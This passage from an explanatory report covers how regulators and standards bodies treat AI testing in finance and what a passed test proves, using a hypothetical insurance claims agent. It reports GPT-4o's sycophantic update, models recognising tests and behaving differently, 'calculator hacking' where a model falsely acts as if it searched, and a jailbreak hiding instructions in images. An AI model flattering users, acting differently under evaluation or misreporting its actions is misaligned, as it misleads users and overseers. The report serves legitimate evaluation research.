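If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it can limit the model's use or watch it more closely. The people who challenge a model need expertise, independence and enough standing to get it changed. Banks should also consider how several models might fail together because they share data or assumptions. Bostandoost and colleagues searched for this kind of failure in a cloud provider's systems.

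These checks are sensible but fall short of a stress test. The 2011 guidance advised banks to try extreme inputs and to test models in conditions outside ordinary expectations. The sections on testing and validation in SR 26-2 omit both recommendations and do not mention deliberate attacks. SR 26-2 discusses changes in customers and markets mainly under monitoring, so a bank that did only what it describes might not discover a weakness like the agent's storm mistakes until after the storm.

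Supervisors also will not criticize a bank merely for disregarding the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of the law or to unsafe practices.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's fraud-scoring model would therefore be covered, but an agent that refunds customers would not. The bank has to use its general risk management to work out suitable controls for the agent.

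In April, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The latest clear evidence on that request is a July 9 briefing from the consultancy CRA, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), which still described it as planned.

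The OCC has since filled part of the gap. On November 4 it issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that applies mainly to generative and agentic AI. Following a recent executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only systems more capable than people.

The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, however simple the technology. For example, the OCC (2026) says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts. By that reasoning, the claims agent's ability to make payments matters more than how advanced its model is.

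According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how important the use is. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, which would include an agent misreading the policy's rule on seawater. For riskier or more independent agents, a bank may also test whether it can detect a failure, suspend the agent and keep serving customers.

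The repeated "may" is deliberate, since the framework creates no requirements or supervisory expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster points out. But it does show banks what examiners might ask about, and a bank with no test results for an agent that moves money would probably have trouble answering.

*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and that in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that attorneys general want Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach of leaving AI agents out of their guidance.

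Supervisors can also ask questions without issuing guidance. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that American regulators are asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. Test results could make a bank's answer more convincing than a written policy would.

### Britain's stress tests of firms

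In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to run AI-specific stress tests so that firms would be ready for a market shock caused by AI. The committee can make recommendations to regulators but can't order them to act.

In November, the Bank of England announced a related plan to include frontier AI (the most capable models) in its 2027 operational resilience test. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) explains that advances in AI agents and in models that anyone can download have made cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years, according to Business Quarter.

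The exercise will test the firms, not their AI models. If the scenario had attackers use an advanced model to disable several firms' payment systems for two days, the Bank would want to know how soon each firm could pay its customers again and how the disruption would affect the rest of the sector. An insurer might do well by switching off its claims agent and having staff make urgent payments by hand. This would show that the insurer could manage without the agent, but not how many storm claims the agent gets wrong.

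The Bank's system-wide exploratory scenario, which examines how a shock spreads between banks, investors and other firms, might come closer to what the committee wanted. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that turmoil caused by AI was one option for the next round, but nobody had decided. The current round, on private markets, already includes a fall in the value of AI companies. Even an exercise about herding, in which trading agents all react alike, would probably examine the agents' combined effect on markets, and each firm would still need to test its own agents.

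FCA rules require British insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly, and not to reject them unreasonably, whether a person or an agent decides the claim. The 63 to 157 customers a year whom the agent may wrongly refuse therefore matter to the regulator, even though no rule specifically requires the insurer to send the agent 600 storm claims.

### Singapore's guidelines and the international standards

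The Monetary Authority of Singapore has taken a broader approach than the American agencies did in SR 26-2. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk management that would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and agents as well as older kinds of models. It consulted on the guidelines until January 31, 2026, and proposed giving firms 12 months to adapt after it issued the final version.

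Under the proposal, a firm would list its uses of AI and judge how much each one matters, based on its possible impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it. The firm would then apply controls in proportion to that judgment, including evaluation and testing before launch and monitoring afterwards. For the claims agent, high reliance would be a reason for more testing, since nobody checks a payment before it goes out. Each firm would choose its own tests and failure limits.

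The same authority's existing guidelines on technology risk are more specific about penetration tests. They advise firms to test systems directly accessible from the internet at least once a year and after major changes. A firm in Singapore could use IMDA's voluntary starter kit, which covers applications built on language models, to decide what to include in an AI test.

International standards offer testing methods that a firm in any country could use. In 2020, the standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a technical report on testing AI-based systems that covers metamorphic testing and ways of combining unusual conditions. In 2025 they published ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, which explains how to apply established software-testing standards to AI. It is a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or experts have not yet agreed on a full standard.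 It belongs to a planned series on testing AI, for which the committee has also begun work on red teaming.

Some work on particular techniques is further along. ISO/IEC 24029-2, a full standard from 2023, describes how to use formal methods (mathematical proofs about a system's behaviour) to assess the robustness of neural networks. These methods suit the insurer's photo classifier better than its claims agent, which has to read emails.

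ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is the standard suppliers are most likely to mention, because they can be certified against it. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. The certificate applies to that management system, so the insurer can't learn from it how often the supplier's model fails.

All these standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. The insurer could write ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 into its contract with a testing firm, but it would still have to add the details of the storm, the number of claims and the 3% limit.

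## What does a passed test prove?

A passed test shows that one version of a system stayed within agreed limits under conditions the testers chose. The claims agent got 18 of 600 storm claims wrong, which is exactly the 3% limit, and the head of claims accepted the risk. The insurer will rely on that result for storms that haven't happened yet, and may still rely on it after the agent has changed.

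### The system changes after the test

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in the company's standard tests, and a small group of trial users had seemed to like it.

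OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before one release, although its researchers were already studying related problems. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. GPT-4o received five major updates in about a year, and each one could have made an OpenAI customer's earlier test results out of date. A more agreeable model might also pay an insurer's customers just because they insisted, and neither the insurer's storm test nor its test of hidden instructions would reveal that.

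### The developers know the test

Developers can tune a system to a test they know, deliberately or not. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites two cases from outside AI. In the 1990s, the software firm Pendragon accused Sun Microsystems of gaming CaffeineMark, Pendragon's speed test. Volkswagen later sold diesel cars whose software cut emissions when it detected an emissions test.

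A language model can also learn about tests from its training data. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research by Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that this knowledge may make a model behave more safely, even if the model never mentions being tested. If the improvement appears only in tests, the score will overstate how safely the model behaves elsewhere.

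The insurer's developers could cause the same problem by correcting the 18 mistakes and rerunning the 600 claims. The agent might then get all 600 right and still get nearly 3% of new storm claims wrong. As with fixed sets of attacks, the testers need new cases, and they should keep some hidden from the developers.

### Different testers find different failures

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) compared six red-teaming exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two early Claude models. Some organisations recruited members of the public, who spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task. Some testers kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harder kinds may have gone untested. Experts had more time, and two of the exercises continued for six or seven months before release. But each organisation's choice of experts influenced which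 risks they examined.

*Security practices in AI development* (2025) adds that a team without enough diversity may miss weaknesses that affect some social groups more than others. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends having members of the public look for failures that experts may not anticipate, for example across languages and cultures. The insurer would learn different things from a fraud investigator, who knows how people fake invoices, and a plumber, who might notice that the agent underpays for pipes behind walls.

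*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five automated safety benchmarks and found that the scores depended on the testing procedure as well as the model. The benchmarks were valid measures of concrete harms, but much less valid for harms that depend on context or people's values.

### The model recognises the test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a pass makes it look safer than it is. A test can also make a model look less safe than it is, because the model may misbehave when it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

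In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, using 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. For each transcript, the researchers asked a model up to five questions, such as whether the conversation seemed to have emerged naturally. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the strongest would do so 89% of the time. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

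Ordinary test design makes it easy for a model to recognise a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts from several standard tests and from real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the test transcripts as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. It relied mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". A claim from "Test Customer" with policy number 000001 would be just as easy to spot.

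The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six open models all represented tests and real use differently somewhere in their internal calculations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. In other experiments, researchers changed models' behaviour by adjusting their awareness of a test, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* notes that the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

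Testers therefore can't correct a score by a standard amount. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The insurer can at least copy the format of real claims, then check whether a model can pick out the test claims when they are mixed with real ones.

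### How well do tests predict live failures?

Few public studies compare test results with failures in live use, partly because developers keep most records of live use private. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI made this comparison directly for language models. They took conversations from an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share that failed as their forecast for live use. After the release, they graded live conversations the same way.

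The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast direction was correct 84% of the time.

OpenAI's existing tests use difficult prompts that have caused misbehaviour before. For the kinds of misbehaviour covered by both the tests and the forecasts, the tests correctly predicted whether the misbehaviour would become more or less common only 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the forecasts. The tests are still useful for exploring rare and severe failures, but a better score was almost no guide to whether ordinary users would see fewer failures.

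The forecasts also had serious limits. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated system and the live one. The study also left out conversations with attached files, so it provides little evidence about an agent that reads invoices.

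For medical devices, researchers have compared live problems with whether a manufacturer had reported a clinical study. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices authorised in the United States:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
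| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Untested devices therefore had three times the recall rate, but they also differed from tested devices in other ways. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical device with no reported safety problems had an estimated one-year recall risk of 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without one, and the ranges around those estimates overlapped widely. The most common problems among recalled devices involved how people used them, which a test of the algorithm alone could miss.

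*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) also found that devices lacking validation had 2.8 times the odds of being recalled. Of the 182 recalls in the study, 43% came within a year of clearance. Neither study can show that testing prevented recalls, since careful manufacturers may both test more and build better devices. Recalls also don't capture failures that nobody reports, and some recalls have nothing to do with the AI.

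The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two more warnings about relying on benchmarks. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. In another study, medical models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions.

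### Is red teaming "security theater"?

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues argued that presenting red teaming as an answer to every AI risk comes close to security theater, meaning measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them. All six exercises they reviewed found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only three resulted in published examples of harmful behaviour, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developers had fixed what the testers found. A company's own testers may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, and outside testers usually have no power to block one.

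This is good evidence that accountability was weak, but it doesn't show that the tests were useless. A developer can reasonably release a model after fixing it, and the review covered only exercises with public reports. The review also found that every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

In January 2025, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues published *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, based on more than 80 operations their team at Microsoft had carried out since 2021. They distinguish red teaming from benchmarking, which compares models on harms that people have already defined. Red teamers can discover new harms and failures specific to one product.

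For example, the team tested a model that accepts both text and images. It usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the testers placed the instructions on an image. In a video-processing application, the team found an outdated component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems. The developers updated the component and cut off its network access without needing a failure rate to justify the repair.

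The Microsoft team accepts that the work of securing AI "will never be complete" and aims to repeat rounds of attack and repair until an attack costs more than it earns. At a success rate of 0.4%, a fraudster needs about 250 emails for each payment of up to £500 from the claims agent. If every payment is the full £500, the attack loses money only when each email costs more than £2. A fraudster with an AI model can write emails for far less, but the insurer could raise the cost by requiring a verified policy for every claim. Microsoft's paper gives case studies but no failure rates from before and after release, so it supports red teaming as a way to find problems but doesn't show how much harm it prevents in live use.

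Later papers focus more on what happens after a test and what people claim from it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, published that July, argues that testing becomes "performative" unless the organisation tracks each problem, repairs it and checks that the repair creates no new ones. It also criticises companies for starting too late, by testing systems they have already built instead of challenging the design.

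*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) asks which claims safety benchmarks can support, and rejects the conclusion that they are nearly worthless. This seems the most useful way to settle the dispute. The paper finds that benchmarks fall short by a factor of about a thousand for rare harms. A small test is still worth running because it may find failures, as long as the insurer doesn't use a clean result to claim that hidden instructions never work.

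### Keeping a result valid

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that developers should test the complete updated system, even if they have already tested each change. The company added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural concerns that it can't measure precisely. The insurer should likewise be willing to delay a launch if a senior handler is uneasy about it, even if the error rate is within the limit.

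Retesting only after known changes isn't enough. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this, but users and their requests also change. The insurer therefore needs both the list of changes that trigger a new test and the expiry dates in its risk register.

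Monitoring can reveal problems between tests, but standard metrics may miss them. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a study by Pandey of seven kinds of failure in live agents. No standard metric detected more than two of the seven. In one case, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the variety of the system's outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. The insurer could miss a similar problem if its agent began sending nearly every customer the same explanation while still paying the right amounts.

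Fraud may also come to light late, as Leest and colleagues point out, so a month without known cases is weak evidence that the agent resisted every hostile email.

Independent testers help because they have less reason to want the system to pass, but they usually have less access to it. Vadlamani and colleagues note that internal teams have the deepest access, while outside researchers and users may observe failures that don't appear in controlled tests. The insurer could give outside testers the logs they need and have them design new test cases.

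The people involved in a test need to measure the same thing. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk more often than others. The developer replied that its scores were fair by a different standard, under which a given score should mean the same risk for every group. Vadlamani and colleagues use the dispute to show that two audits of the same data can reach opposite conclusions if nobody has settled which standard to apply.

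### Checking the claims agent's forecast

Suppose a storm in January brings 4,000 claims, not counting the seawater claims that go to staff. The test predicts that the agent will get 3% of the 4,000 wrong, or 120 mistakes costing £36,000. Staff review one claim in 20, chosen at random, using the test's definition of a mistake.

They find 11 mistakes in 200 claims, or 5.5%, compared with a forecast of six. No batch of 20 contains three mistakes, so the rule for stopping the agent doesn't apply. If the true error rate hadn't changed since the test, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The head of claims asks two senior handlers to check another 400 claims, which costs about £9,600, and they find 22 more mistakes. The rate across all 600 claims is still 5.5%, but the 95% interval now runs from 3.9% to 7.6%, entirely above the limit.

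The insurer next has to find out whether the claims or the agent differed from the test. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running a model on its own live conversations in the test environment. The insurer can do the same by sending the 600 reviewed claims to the frozen copy of the agent:

| Agent | Claims | Mistakes in 600 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Tested copy | Original test claims | 18 (3.0%) |
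| Tested copy | January storm claims | 20 (3.3%) |
| Live agent | January storm claims | 33 (5.5%) |

The new claims were only slightly harder for the copy, so most of the increase comes from a difference between the copy and the live agent. The engineers compare the decisions the two made and find that the live agent has been consulting last year's policy document. If the copy had also made 33 mistakes, the engineers would have looked for a kind of damage that was missing from the test.

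At an error rate of 5.5%, the agent would make about 220 mistakes on the storm's 4,000 claims, costing £66,000, nearly twice the forecast. Staff take over storm claims while the engineers replace the document, and the testers then run a new set of claims through the live configuration. Staff also recheck the claims the agent has already decided, because some customers are still waiting for money they are owed under the current policy.
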